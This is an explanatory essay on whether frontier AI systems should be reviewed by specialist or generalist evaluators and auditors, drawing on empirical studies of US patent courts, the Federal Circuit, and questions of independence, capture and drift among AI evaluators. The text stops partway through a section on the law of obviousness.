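# Specialist versus generalist reviewers for overseeing frontier AI systems

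## What makes a reviewer a specialist or a generalist?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a handful of companies, called developers, build them. Outsiders increasingly review their work. Evaluators test what a system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold, while auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a standard and report a conclusion. Whoever sets up such a review has to choose between specialists, who do little else and know the technology closely, and generalists, who have broader duties and know it less well. Courts have faced a similar choice for more than a century, and scholars have studied the results, so much of the available evidence concerns judges. That evidence applies to AI review only by analogy. A judge normally hears two opposing sides and gives public reasons, while an AI evaluator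 often deals with one company and needs its permission to see anything.

Choosing between specialist and generalist reviewers is awkward in AI because people who know the technology well tend to be close to its developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, described outside assessment as a young field with few organizations. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that developers and safety officials regard the research community as small and close-knit and consider developers' staff well suited to evaluating models. Critics see the same overlap as a conflict of interest. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and wants an audit team to mirror the development team role for role. Taken literally,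 this would lead auditors to recruit from the companies they audit, since few other places train people for those roles.

### Three meanings of "specialist"

A reviewer is any person or body that judges someone else's work or conduct, such as a judge, an auditor, a patent examiner, or a member of a grant panel. A specialist reviewer works mainly in one field, has deep technical knowledge of it, or both. A generalist reviewer works across many fields and has no deep technical knowledge of the one under review.

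People use "specialist" for someone with technical training, for someone with long experience of one kind of case, and for someone who hears cases in only one field. A person can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, a judge with no scientific training may have written dozens of patent opinions. *Judicial Specialization and Ideological Decision Making in the US Courts of Appeals* (Curry and Miller, 2015) treats subject-matter expertise, specialization in writing opinions and judicial experience as separate variables, even though the judges it studies sit on courts that hear nearly every kind of case.

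Some courts do combine the three. Lawrence Baum found in *Judicial Specialization and the Adjudication of Immigration Cases* (2010) that all 32 judges then on the US Tax Court had substantial experience in tax law before their appointment. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance instead uses generalist judges from other federal courts, who serve part-time.

Another view is that reviewing is itself a specialty, whatever the subject. Oldfather's *Judging, Expertise, and the Rule of Law* cites Judge Richard Posner's remark that judges already specialize, in judging. They weigh arguments and records for a living. By that reasoning, an experienced bank examiner sent to an AI developer would be an expert in examining but a novice in AI, while a machine-learning researcher on a first audit would be the reverse.

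Baum treats specialization as a continuum, from judges for whom no field is a large part of the work to judges who hear cases in only one field. He suggests that if the boundaries between fields were clear, one could score each judge with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. The index would be the sum of the squares of each field's share of the judge's work. A judge who splits time evenly among ten fields would score 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. A judge who spends half their time on patents and a tenth on each of five other fields would score 0.3, and a judge with a single field would score 1.

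### Concentration of reviewers and concentration of cases

That score describes the reviewer's workload but not how many other reviewers handle the same kind of case, which Baum argues deserves separate attention. Reviewer concentration is how much of a reviewer's work lies in one field, while case concentration is how far the cases in one field go to a small number of reviewers. The two often rise together, but not always. For example, the United States has more than 300 bankruptcy judges, all of them specialists, and each handles only a small share of the country's bankruptcies.

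Four kinds of reviewer show how the measures can diverge:

| Reviewer | Reviewer concentration | Case concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge with a general docket | Low | Low |
| Federal Circuit, the US patent appeals court | Moderate | High for patent appeals |
| Large accounting firm | Low across industries | High for audits of the largest listed companies |
| Small nonprofit that only evaluates AI models | High | High while such groups are few |

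Only the trial judge is easy to classify as a specialist or a generalist. *Where Are We Going?* (Kritzer, 2011), a review of Baum's book on specialized courts, classes the Federal Circuit as a court with concentrated cases but unconcentrated judges, because its judges hear several kinds of dispute besides patents. The court belongs somewhere in the middle of a continuum from specialist to generalist.

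Whether the accounting firm is a specialist or a generalist depends on the field. Its staff specialize in auditing but, as a group, are generalists about the businesses they audit, though an individual partner may audit only banks. Its case concentration is high because a handful of such firms audit most of the largest listed companies. If the same firm took on AI developers, that work would be a tiny part of its business.

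The nonprofit resembles METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI models. Its reviewer concentration is high by design, but its case concentration is high only because the field is young. Case concentration would fall if many more evaluators set up and developers used them.

How concentrated cases are also depends on whether they are counted by court or by judge. Kritzer gives the Tax Court as an example of specialist judges without concentrated cases, since taxpayers can also sue in two other courts. But by his own figures, the Tax Court disposed of over 32,000 tax cases in fiscal 2009 and the other two courts of about 1,500, so the Tax Court handled roughly 95 percent. The index exceeds 0.9 when calculated from the courts' shares, but drops to about 0.03 when calculated from individual judges' shares, assuming that some thirty Tax Court judges split the work evenly. The judges' figure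 is relevant to how consistent rulings will be, though the courts' figure may be more important to a party hoping to influence appointments.

Of the two measures, case concentration seems to have more effect on outcomes. In Kritzer's summary, Baum concludes that people who create specialized courts to obtain certain outcomes have mixed success, and that they succeed more often by concentrating cases than by concentrating judges. For AI, this means that a wider pool of evaluators could matter as much as how deeply any one evaluator knows the field.

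### Independence, capture and drift

Independence is freedom from financial, career, social and access ties that could change what a reviewer finds or reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists independence as a requirement separate from expertise. On financial ties, it says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. On career ties, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which would require people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

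Social ties are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Developers let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The government evaluators at UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, apply the idea of independence to the choice of which risks to test for as well. An evaluator who works from a developer's list of risks is only partly independent, even if they report the results honestly.

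Capture is a lasting tilt of a reviewer toward the interests of a party under review, whether through appointment, money, career prospects or shared outlook. It differs from a lack of independence, which means having ties that are visible in advance and may do no harm. Capture shows in the pattern of findings, and it can occur without any tie that a disclosure form would pick up. Baum gives the example of patent lawyers, who tend to favor a lenient standard for granting patents. A court filled with them may lean that way in its rulings even if nobody has paid or pressured anyone. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to staff and systems, raise the same worry. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and come to see the staff almost as friends.

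Repeat players have the best chance of capturing a reviewer. They appear before the same reviewer often, as the Internal Revenue Service does in the Tax Court, so they have reason and opportunity to shape the reviewer's approach. Doctrinal drift, in which a specialized body's rules gradually move away from those of the wider system it belongs to, can happen without a repeat player. A court can drift because its judges and lawyers talk mainly to one another, and the drift may benefit nobody in particular.

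### The standard arguments as hypotheses

Supporters of specialized courts promise accuracy, speed and uniformity, which Baum calls the "neutral virtues" because they favor no side. Opponents predict tunnel vision, capture and isolation from other areas of law. Lawyers have made both sets of claims for decades, often without saying what evidence would prove them wrong.

The main argument for specialist AI reviewers is that they would be more accurate. Oldfather traces this argument to Judge Henry Friendly's question whether the concepts in a body of law are "readily within the reach of any competent lawyer". If they are not, generalists should make more mistakes. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a higher court overturns, is an imperfect test of this because it measures agreement with the higher court, which can itself be mistaken. Kritzer reports that Baum found little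 meaningful evidence either way about the quality of decisions. Drawing on psychological research into expertise, Oldfather expects specialists to be quicker than generalists but doubts that their decisions will generally be better.

Speed is easier to check, since courts record when cases open and close. A specialist starts each case with more background and should need less time, but may also notice more in the case and spend longer on it. Some tribunals are fast because of their design. Kritzer points to appeals over unemployment benefits, where federal rules impose strict timetables.

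Uniformity depends less on knowledge than on the number of people deciding. One court with one view will be consistent whether or not its judges are experts. But Baum warns against expecting too much uniformity from a single court. The Federal Circuit decides most cases in panels of three, and its judges have taken different approaches to interpreting patents' wording.

Tunnel vision is the predicted tendency of someone who has seen a thousand similar cases to overlook a feature that a newcomer would notice. Oldfather takes this concern seriously but also describes the opposite effect, in which a specialist notices more details because earlier cases have shown that they can matter. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by field.

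*Judicial Specialization, Litigant Influence, and Substantive Policy* (Baum, 1977) describes how interest groups might capture a specialized court. An insurance company has little reason to care who becomes a judge on any particular trial court. If one court heard every insurance case, the company would have a very large stake in who sat on it. The company would also have more influence, because it could claim a legitimate interest in appointments and its lawyers would regularly appear before the same judges. The judges' expertise offers limited protection, since they acquire much of it from the litigants who argue before them. Baum allows that two well-organized groups may exert equal influence and leave outcomes unchanged. A private evaluation of an AI model may lack the opposing side that court cases usually have.

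An isolated specialist court would make rules that outsiders no longer recognize or that a higher court keeps correcting. Isolation comes partly from a loss of competition, because a single court never sees how others would have handled the same problem. Some critics add that repetitive work and lower prestige will discourage the most able candidates, but this is hard to test.

These effects may not appear everywhere. Baum's *Specializing the Courts* (2010), the broadest survey of the subject, finds that specialization changes what courts decide only under certain conditions.

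### How US federal courts fit together

Most of the court evidence comes from the American federal system, which has three levels. The 94 district courts are the trial courts, which determine the facts and apply the law to them, according to U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*. The 13 courts of appeals check whether the trial court or a federal agency applied the law correctly. They usually cannot hear new evidence and must work from the trial record, according to the Fifth Circuit Library. Twelve of them each cover a region, while the Federal Circuit takes particular types of cases from the whole country. The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases and accepts about 100 to 150 of the more than 7,000 requests it receives each year, according to U.S. Courts, so for most litigants the court of appeals makes the final decision.

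This arrangement lets researchers compare how often generalist appeals judges overturn the specialists and generalists below them, and how regional courts differ on the same question. When one court takes over a whole field, researchers lose the second comparison, and the only outside check is the Supreme Court, which rarely intervenes. Much specialist judging also happens outside the courts. Kritzer counted over a million federal trial-like proceedings in a year, three-quarters of them in bodies not called courts, such as the tribunals for disability benefits. AI evaluators have no equivalent of an appeals court above them, so nobody can compute a reversal rate for their reports.

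### Finding facts, setting standards, deciding what follows

Reviewing an AI system involves finding facts (whether the model can help someone build a weapon, and whether the safeguards prevent it), setting standards (how much of that ability is too much), and deciding what to do (release the model, delay it, or require a fix first). A person well equipped for one of these tasks may be no better qualified than anyone else for the others. Technical training helps with finding facts. It helps less with judging how much risk the public should bear, because the people exposed to that risk have a stake in the answer, and training is no substitute for that stake. Deciding what to do requires authority and someone who will be accountable for the result.

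Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer applies safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside assessors can support this process, mainly by confirming that the tests measure what they should. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose go further. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. They would also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, which requires that someone has written standards worth applying.

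In practice the tasks overlap. Oldfather imagines a legal rule under which three factors decide a case, and a specialist judge who has learned from long experience to treat ten features as significant. If the other seven affect how the judge reads the facts, the standard has changed without anyone announcing it. An AI evaluator can change the standard in the same way by choosing which dangers to test for and how hard to push the model before calling it safe enough.

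## Do specialized judges decide cases more accurately?

Researchers have studied this question most often in American patent trials. Generalist district judges hear these trials, but some have heard hundreds of patent cases and others almost none. The same court, the Federal Circuit, hears appeals from all of them. If experience with patents makes judges more accurate, the Federal Circuit should reverse the experienced ones less often.

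Much of the research concerns claim construction, in which a judge decides what disputed words in a patent's claims mean. The claims are listed at the end of the patent, and each is a single sentence that defines what the inventor owns. The judge has to interpret the disputed words before anyone can say whether a rival product infringes the patent. *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation* (Semet, 2019) gives the example of an Apple patent application for a device with a flexible portion that lets it fold. A court might have to decide how far something must bend to count as flexible. In 1996 the Supreme Court gave this task to judges rather than juries, and the Federal Circuit soon decided to review their interpretations without deferring to them.

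### Does practice help?

*Practice Makes Perfect?* (Schwartz, 2008) covers the Federal Circuit's 952 decisions on district courts' claim constructions from April 1996 to June 2007, involving 453 district judges and a few magistrates. In 206 cases, the court affirmed without writing an opinion, so Schwartz's coders read the lawyers' briefs to identify the dispute. The Federal Circuit overturned or sent back 29.7 percent of the cases because of a mistake in claim construction.

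Practice made no visible difference to how often judges were reversed. The reversal rate was 29.6 percent for judges on their first such appeal and 27.8 percent for judges with five or more earlier appeals. It was 50 percent for judges with exactly four earlier appeals, but that group had only 30 cases. Judges did no better after their first reversal. Schwartz also counted how many patent lawsuits each judge had handled, including those that were never appealed. Judges with ten or fewer lawsuits had a reversal rate of 26.3 percent, and those with more than 150 had a rate of 27.1 percent.

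Schwartz considered three explanations. Claim language may be so open-ended that there is no settled skill to learn. Trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn it. Or the Federal Circuit's opinions may teach judges little that they can use in later cases. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also include few judges with many appeals, the group that matters most here. Only thirty judges had five or more appeals, and most had one or two. Schwartz also compared raw rates, without adjusting for how hard the cases were.

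*Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication* (Kesan and Ball, 2011) differs mainly in making that adjustment. Experienced patent judges tend to sit in districts that attract a lot of patent litigation, and if those districts also attract difficult technology, the difficulty could hide any benefit from experience. Kesan and Ball extracted 809 appealed rulings on patent issues from cases filed between 1995 and 2003. Their statistical model controlled for the district, the type of technology, the legal issue, and whether an appeals judge dissented, which they treated as a sign of a hard case.

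The raw figures show no clear link between a judge's patent experience and how often the Federal Circuit affirmed the judge's rulings. It fully affirmed 61 percent of rulings by the five judges with the most patent experience, and 62 percent for the hundred most experienced. After the adjustments, though, experience did seem to help. For a typical infringement ruling, the estimated chance of at least partial reversal was 26 percent if the judge had heard 11 patent cases and 19 percent if the judge had heard 60. Recent experience had a stronger effect. The estimated chance was 26 percent for a judge who had heard three patent cases in the past three years and 16 percent for one who had heard 28. The total number of years a judge had served made no difference.

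The gains were uneven across issues:

| Issue on appeal | Measure of experience | Chance of reversal, less experienced | Chance of reversal, more experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement, apart from claim construction | Recent patent cases | 45% | 15% |
| Claim construction | Recent patent cases | 48% | 33% |
| Claim construction | All earlier claim construction rulings, 5 against 20 | 48% | 44% |

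Kesan and Ball disagree with Schwartz less than it first appears. Schwartz studied only claim construction, where Kesan and Ball found some of the smaller gains from experience and no detectable effect from a judge's total number of past patent cases. Averaged over all issues, experience reduced the chance that the Federal Circuit would find some error but had no clear effect on the chance that it would reject the whole ruling. Kesan and Ball also warned against using their model to predict reversals, since it explained only a modest part of the variation.

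### The Patent Pilot Program

Congress tested specialization directly through a ten-year Patent Pilot Program, which it created by law in January 2011 and which began that September in fourteen district courts. The law's sponsors blamed the high reversal rate on inexperience, and their premise, according to the congressional record, was that "practice makes perfect, or at least better." Judges volunteered to take extra patent cases, and a colleague who was randomly assigned one could pass it to a volunteer. The law also provided money for training and for clerks with scientific backgrounds.

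Semet examined the program at its halfway point, using 25,223 patent cases filed between September 2011 and September 2016. Pilot judges had more practice, having presided over a median of 81 patent cases in five years, compared with 28 for other judges. But few cases reach a decision on appeal, and the main analysis uses only 434 observations. In these, the Federal Circuit completely overturned about 15 percent of decisions and partly overturned others. Pilot judges did slightly worse in the raw figures, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

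Controlling for the legal issue, the technology, the judge's experience and other factors did not change the result. Semet also used propensity score matching, which pairs cases that looked equally likely to go before a pilot judge and compares those that did with those that did not, and again found no effect. A five-year review by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had reached a similar conclusion in 2016. It found that the Federal Circuit at least partly upheld 91 percent of appealed pilot cases and 88 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

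Semet's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the program affected accuracy. It implies that the odds of complete reversal were about 11 percent lower for pilot judges, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 64 percent lower to 120 percent higher. That range easily includes an improvement as large as the one Kesan and Ball found, as well as a real deterioration.

The comparison group also included many specialists. Delaware, one of the busiest patent courts in the country, was not in the program, and one of its judges had closed almost 700 patent cases in five years. Semet still found no effect after counting Delaware's judges as specialists. Pilot judges did make a different mix of mistakes. Claim construction accounted for 31 percent of their main errors, compared with 39 percent for other judges. Almost a quarter of pilot judges' errors were wrongly refusing a preliminary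 injunction, an order to stop the alleged infringement before trial.

### What a reversal rate measures

All of these studies treat the Federal Circuit's answer as the right one, because nobody has an independent record of the correct answers. A trial ruling can count as an error only if the parties don't settle, the loser appeals and sees the appeal through, and the appeals court reaches the issue. In Semet's data, almost 90 percent of cases settled in some way, and the loser saw an appeal through in fewer than 5 percent. If the appeals court finds that a product does not infringe, it may never decide whether the trial judge was also right that the patent was invalid. Researchers must also decide how to classify rulings that were partly right.

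Both the decision to appeal and the way researchers count outcomes can distort the comparison. If losing parties hesitated to appeal a respected patent judge's rulings, only the closest calls would reach the Federal Circuit, and an excellent judge could have a mediocre record there. Schwartz thought this bias was probably slight, because so much money is at stake in patent cases that the loser has reason to appeal whoever the judge was. Choices about counting can matter more. Leaving out the 206 decisions without an opinion, all of which were affirmances, would raise Schwartz's reversal rate from 29.7 percent to about 38 percent. A review of this literature, *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016), notes that researchers discuss other people's results only briefly, which makes such differences easy to miss.

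Even with a perfect sample of cases, a fall in the reversal rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a trial judge and the appeals court each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent of cases, and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. They agree 68 percent of the time, so the reversal rate is 32 percent. It can fall from there in three ways:

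- The judge gets better. If the judge is now right 90 percent of the time, the two courts agree in 74 percent of cases and the reversal rate falls to 26 percent. A judge who was never wrong would still have a reversal rate of 20 percent, all of it due to the appeals court's mistakes.
- The judge learns to imitate the appeals court, mistakes included. The reversal rate falls to zero, and the judge is still right only 80 percent of the time.
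- The appeals court starts to defer to the judge. If it lets half of their disagreements stand, the reversal rate falls to 16 percent, though the judge decides exactly as before.

In this example, reversals fall least when judges become more accurate. A large fall is therefore more reason to suspect imitation or deference than greater skill. Imitation has some value, because litigants want to know in advance how their cases will end, but it does not make the rulings more correct.

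### Learning or trust?

Lemley and Miller (2014), in *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em?*, found such a drop among district judges whom the Federal Circuit had invited to sit on one of its panels, an arrangement known as sitting by designation. They studied claim construction appeals over twelve and a half years. Before their visits, the Federal Circuit had reversed these judges slightly more often than judges who never visited. After the visits, their reversal rate fell by half. According to a summary in Written Description's *Lemley & Miller* (2014), the court found error in 15.7 percent of appeals from judges who had already sat on a claim construction appeal, and in 33.1 percent of appeals from judges who had never visited.

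Lemley and Miller concluded that judges were reversed less often after a week at the appeals court because the appeals judges had come to trust colleagues they now knew personally. The abstract of their journal version credits personal relationships, "not learning patent law." The drop remained after they accounted for years on the bench, the number of earlier patent cases and the timing of the appeal. It also seemed to hold for visiting judges who never heard a claim construction appeal there and so had little chance to learn that skill.

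That group included only a few judges, so the evidence is only suggestive. Visiting judges might also have learned to imitate the court's habits of thought without becoming more accurate. And as the Written Description post notes, the court may trust a visitor's work or may be reluctant to embarrass an acquaintance, and the data do not separate the two. Still, Semet found the same pattern in later cases and on issues beyond claim construction, where judges who had visited were about 11 percent less likely to be completely reversed. In the same analysis, neither pilot status nor the number of past patent cases made any difference.

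The result raises the same concern for AI. If evaluators' findings are checked mainly by their former colleagues, a high rate of agreement may reflect how small the field is more than the quality of the testing.

### Experience changes who wins

*Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?* (Lemley, Li and Urban, 2014) found that the more patent cases a judge had handled, the less likely the judge was to rule for the patent's owner. This pattern held for rulings on whether a product infringed the patent, but not for rulings on whether the patent was valid, and it was not due to a few unusual judges.

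Most of the difference came from judges with almost no experience. According to Semet's account of the study, the judges who favored patent owners were those who made fewer than one final ruling in a patent case every three years. After a modest number of cases, further specialization made no difference. Lemley and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that judges were learning in some way. Judges who know patent law may be more confident about ending a weak case before trial. They may also have grown skeptical after seeing many patent owners claim more than they invented.

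Win rates don't show whether the skeptical judges are more accurate, because the rates would look the same whether the judges had learned to spot overreaching or had started to see it everywhere. Semet also found that pilot judges ruled for patent owners less often, yet the Federal Circuit reversed them about as often as it reversed other judges. So specialization at the trial level seems to have moved outcomes toward accused infringers without a measurable gain in accuracy. This gives anyone designing a review body a reason to ask which side a specialist's experience tends to favor, even when nobody doubts the specialist's honesty.

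### Better experiments, outside patents

Patent owners have some choice over where they sue, and the judges in the pilot volunteered, so it is hard to know whether specialization caused any difference between judges. Researchers in other areas of law have studied settings where chance or the timing of a reform determined who heard a case, and have also looked at outcomes other than reversal.

*Specialization in Criminal Courts* (Golestani, Owens and Raissian, 2021) studied domestic violence cases in Nashville, Tennessee, where cases were assigned to specialized or ordinary courtrooms almost at random. The specialized court convicted a smaller share of defendants, but its defendants were no more likely to face a new domestic violence charge in the following three years. This measure is closer to a test of good judgment than a reversal rate because it reflects what defendants did afterwards.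 The result could mean that the court spared people whom a conviction would not have deterred, or that some later violence never led to a charge.

Chinese cities set up specialized bankruptcy courts at different times. Li and Ponticelli (2020), in *Going Bankrupt in China*, used these differences in timing to compare the specialized courts with ordinary civil courts and found that they finished cases about a third faster. They attribute this partly to better-trained judges and partly to greater independence from local politicians. A new specialized court usually brings several other changes along with knowledge of the subject.

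Bankruptcy judges in the United States are all specialists, and courts assign their cases at random, so comparing new judges with experienced ones isolates the effect of experience. In *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience*, Iverson, Madsen, Wang and colleagues found that large companies' bankruptcies took longer under newly appointed judges, despite these judges' long legal careers. General legal ability evidently did not make up for their lack of time in the job.

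### When experience builds skill

The way people acquire expertise may partly explain why experience helps bankruptcy judges more clearly than it helps patent judges. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuitions, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions only when their field has regularities they can learn and they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. People can make such forecasts for decades and grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

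District judges have poor conditions for learning claim construction. Kesan and Ball found that 40 percent of the judges in their data presided over only about one patent case a year. Feedback is even rarer, since the judges in Schwartz's study averaged 2.3 claim construction appeals each in eleven years, and many others had none. It also comes late, because the Federal Circuit almost never reviews a claim construction until the whole case is over. Schwartz knew of one exception in thirteen years. The court's decision may consist only of the word "affirmed." A panel may review every disputed term or stop once it has settled the case. Whether a ruling is upheld might also depend on which of the court's judges are on the panel.

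This view fits the mixed results. Kesan and Ball found that recent cases help more than old ones, as one would expect if the skill fades without use. Semet suggested that the pilot program might need more time, because the Federal Circuit reviews only a few cases a year even from participating judges. But more time would not help much if the feedback itself is poor. Bankruptcy judges can at least get feedback by watching a company's case unfold from month to month.

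AI evaluators get quick feedback on some tasks and little or none on others. Someone who tries to break a model's safeguards learns within minutes whether an attack worked, and can try again a hundred times that week. Someone who judges that a model is safe to release may wait months for any sign of a mistake, and by then developers will have replaced the model with one that behaves differently. If nothing bad happens, the reviewer won't know whether the judgment was sound or lucky. Experience is therefore more likely to produce expertise in the first job than in the second, even for someone who has reviewed many models.

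### Speed and consistency

The evidence on accuracy is weak and mixed. The evidence on speed is better, and it consistently suggests that judges with more specialized experience finish cases sooner. Kesan and Ball compared a judge who had seen one patent case in the past three years with one who had seen 21, and estimated that the second would finish a case about a month sooner. That was a saving of around 10 percent, since the median patent case at the time lasted nine or ten months. The Federal Judicial Center's review found that pilot judges closed cases 8 percent faster than their colleagues. Both gains are modest compared with those in China's bankruptcy courts, but the two estimates are similar even though they come from different data.

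Kesan and Ball found weak evidence that judges with more patent experience were slightly more likely to take a case to a ruling. This doesn't support the worry that specialists save time by pushing the parties to settle, which would leave fewer rulings for others to learn from. Semet found that pilot judges saw somewhat more settlements, but much of the difference in how cases ended came from one court, the Eastern District of Texas, which has unusual procedures and attracts companies that file many suits.

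Consistency is the least studied of the three, and the evidence favors specialists less clearly than their supporters expect. Patent owners won more than two-thirds of the time in Northern California and less than half the time in Delaware. Both districts have long experience with patents, although the cases they hear may differ. Expertise can even increase disagreement among judges. In *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts*, Miller and Curry (2009) studied Federal Circuit judges' votes on whether inventions were too obvious to patent. Among judges with both a technical degree and a background in patent practice, President Clinton's appointees voted to strike down the patent 55 percent of the time and President Reagan's did so 25 percent of the time. Among judges without that background, politics made no significant difference. Miller and Curry argue that experts care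 more about these cases, so their broader views about property and monopoly influence their votes.

None of these researchers could observe two judges deciding the same case, which a direct test of consistency would require. Such a test would be hard to arrange in a court but fairly easy with AI. Several specialists and several generalists could separately review the same model and the same test results, and researchers could then measure how much the members of each group agree.

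## Do specialized courts drift away from the wider law?

The studies of patent trials treat the Federal Circuit's rulings as correct. But the Federal Circuit is itself a specialized court, and by the 2000s critics in universities, in two federal agencies and apparently on the Supreme Court thought it was getting important questions wrong. Some said it was too generous to patent owners, and others said its rules no longer fit the rest of the law. Only the second complaint is about drift, though many of the same decisions prompted both.

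### Why Congress created the court

Until 1982, the regional courts of appeals heard appeals from patent trials, and they applied the same statute very differently. By then the Eighth Circuit, which covers part of the Midwest, had not upheld a patent in twenty-five years, as Lemley notes in *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026). Patent owners and their opponents each tried to get their cases heard in regions that favored their side. Some also feared that inventors would keep their work secret rather than risk relying on a patent.

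Congress responded by sending nearly all patent appeals to one new court. To keep the judges from specializing too much, it also gave them other work, such as trade disputes and federal employment cases. In 2007, patents took up about 35 percent of the judges' time, according to Miller and Curry.

Howard Markey, later the Federal Circuit's first chief judge, told Congress that someone who does brain surgery every day will be quicker at it than someone who does it once every couple of years. *In Search of Institutional Identity* (Dreyfuss, 2008), which recounts the hearings, also quotes a congressman who called patents "the most unattractive thing about being a Federal judge." Opponents raised the usual objections to specialized courts, including tunnel vision and capture.

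### What happened to patents

After 1982, patents became much harder to overturn. Lemley puts the share of litigated patents that courts upheld as valid at 36 percent in the 1970s and about 55 percent in the decades since. Hou, Png and Xiong, in *The Federal Circuit Enriched Patent Owners Without Eliciting Better Inventions*, found a larger change in a different set of decisions, which included both trials and appeals:

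| Outcome | 1968–1982 (1,299 cases) | 1986–2000 (1,260 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Patent invalid | 58% | 24% |
| Patent valid but not infringed | 11% | 34% |
| Patent valid and infringed | 31% | 42% |

Patent owners gained less than the first row suggests. The share of patents held invalid fell by 34 percentage points, but the share of cases that owners won outright rose by only 11. Henry and Turner (2006), in *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation*, explain the gap. The Federal Circuit was much more reluctant than the earlier appeals courts to affirm a ruling that a patent was invalid, but no more reluctant to affirm a ruling that nobody had infringed it. According to Hou and colleagues' account of that study, trial courts in response became half as likely to find a patent invalid, and owners who lost on validity became about a quarter more likely to appeal.

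Other things changed in those years besides the new court. The Supreme Court widened the range of things people could patent in 1980 and 1981, and Congress encouraged universities to seek patents. Juries decided about 8 percent of patent trials in 1978 and more than 70 percent by 1995. *Technological Change and the Evolution of Patent Rights* (Rogerson, 2025) describes recurring cycles of stronger and weaker patent rights and a theory that ties them to waves of new technology. If that theory is right, some of the swing might have happened under the old system too.

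Two findings still point to the court. Henry and Turner (2016), in *Across Five Eras*, searched decisions from 1929 to 2006 for sudden changes and found that the validity rate jumped around 1983, just after the court opened. The size of the shift also varied by region. Hou and colleagues built an index of how far rulings in each region moved toward patent owners, adjusting for patent type and case features. The index rose by 107 percent on average, with regional changes ranging from a 2 percent fall in Colorado to a 400 percent rise in Massachusetts.

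Those percentages are hard to interpret because the index measures every region from an arbitrary zero, the position of one regional court before 1982. The more important finding is that regions that had been hardest on patents moved furthest, as one would expect if a single court was moving them all toward its own view. More juries or a computer boom would not obviously have that effect. *The Economics of a Centralized Judiciary* (Atkinson, Marco and Turner, 2007) confirms that regions differed significantly before 1982. Hou and colleagues still found differences afterwards, so the regions did not fully converge.

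None of this proves drift. If the regional courts had been too hostile to patents, the new court may simply have corrected them.

### How a specialized court can drift

In most areas of federal law, a dozen regional courts can answer the same question differently for years. Judges in one region see how another region's rule works and can copy it or argue against it. Lawyers call this percolation. Eventually the regions agree, or the Supreme Court chooses one rule after hearing well-developed arguments on each side. *The Federal Circuit as an Institution* (Dreyfuss, 2010) argues that percolation became impossible once a single court heard every patent appeal. Its judges can still disagree, but the losing view does not become law anywhere, so nobody finds out how it would have worked.

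The Federal Circuit also started with a specialist court's precedents. In 1982 it adopted those of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which had reviewed the Patent Office's decisions, and the regional courts' patent precedents lost their force. Over the next three years it made patents harder to challenge, for example by requiring clear and convincing evidence that a patent was invalid and by narrowing the range of earlier inventions that a challenger could cite.

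A precedent of this kind is hard to overturn because a three-judge panel in any federal court of appeals, specialized or not, generally has to follow earlier panels unless the full court, sitting "en banc", overrules them. A regional court's mistaken panel decision binds only its own region, but a mistaken patent decision by the Federal Circuit binds the whole country. Some of the Federal Circuit's faults may therefore come from the normal rules for handling precedent, which do more damage when there are no rival courts. Bock (2023) suggests using the court to test new rules for handling precedent, since its isolation makes it easy to follow how one area of law develops.

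The people around the Federal Circuit tend to share an outlook. Anyone who practices before the Patent Office needs scientific or technical training, and some of the court's judges had been patent practitioners. Bock argues that expertise may prevent a judge from noticing that a precedent needs repair. In *The Federal Circuit*, Dreyfuss (2004) reported complaints that the court paid less attention to academic research than other courts did. Those complaints came largely from informal conversations with lawyers and academics, so they are weak evidence of how the judges reasoned.

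Some of the drift may have come from the Federal Circuit's judges trying to help generalists. They knew that trial judges with no technical background would have to apply their rulings to difficult technology, so they had reason to write simple, firm rules. Dreyfuss thinks this distorted the law, because a rule that is easy to apply may not best serve innovation.

An AI evaluator could drift in a similar way if its test methods became the industry standard and no rival group tried different ones. But developers keep replacing their models, which would probably force the evaluator to revise its methods more often than a court revises its precedents.

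### Obviousness, from the court's rule to the Supreme Court's correction

Nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Obviousness is hard to judge fairly because most inventions combine existing things, and many combinations look easy once someone has made them. In 1961 the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals began to guard against hindsight by asking whether anything had pointed inventors toward the combination. The Federal Circuit turned this question into a requirement that a challenger who relied on several earlier inventions show a "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" to combine them.

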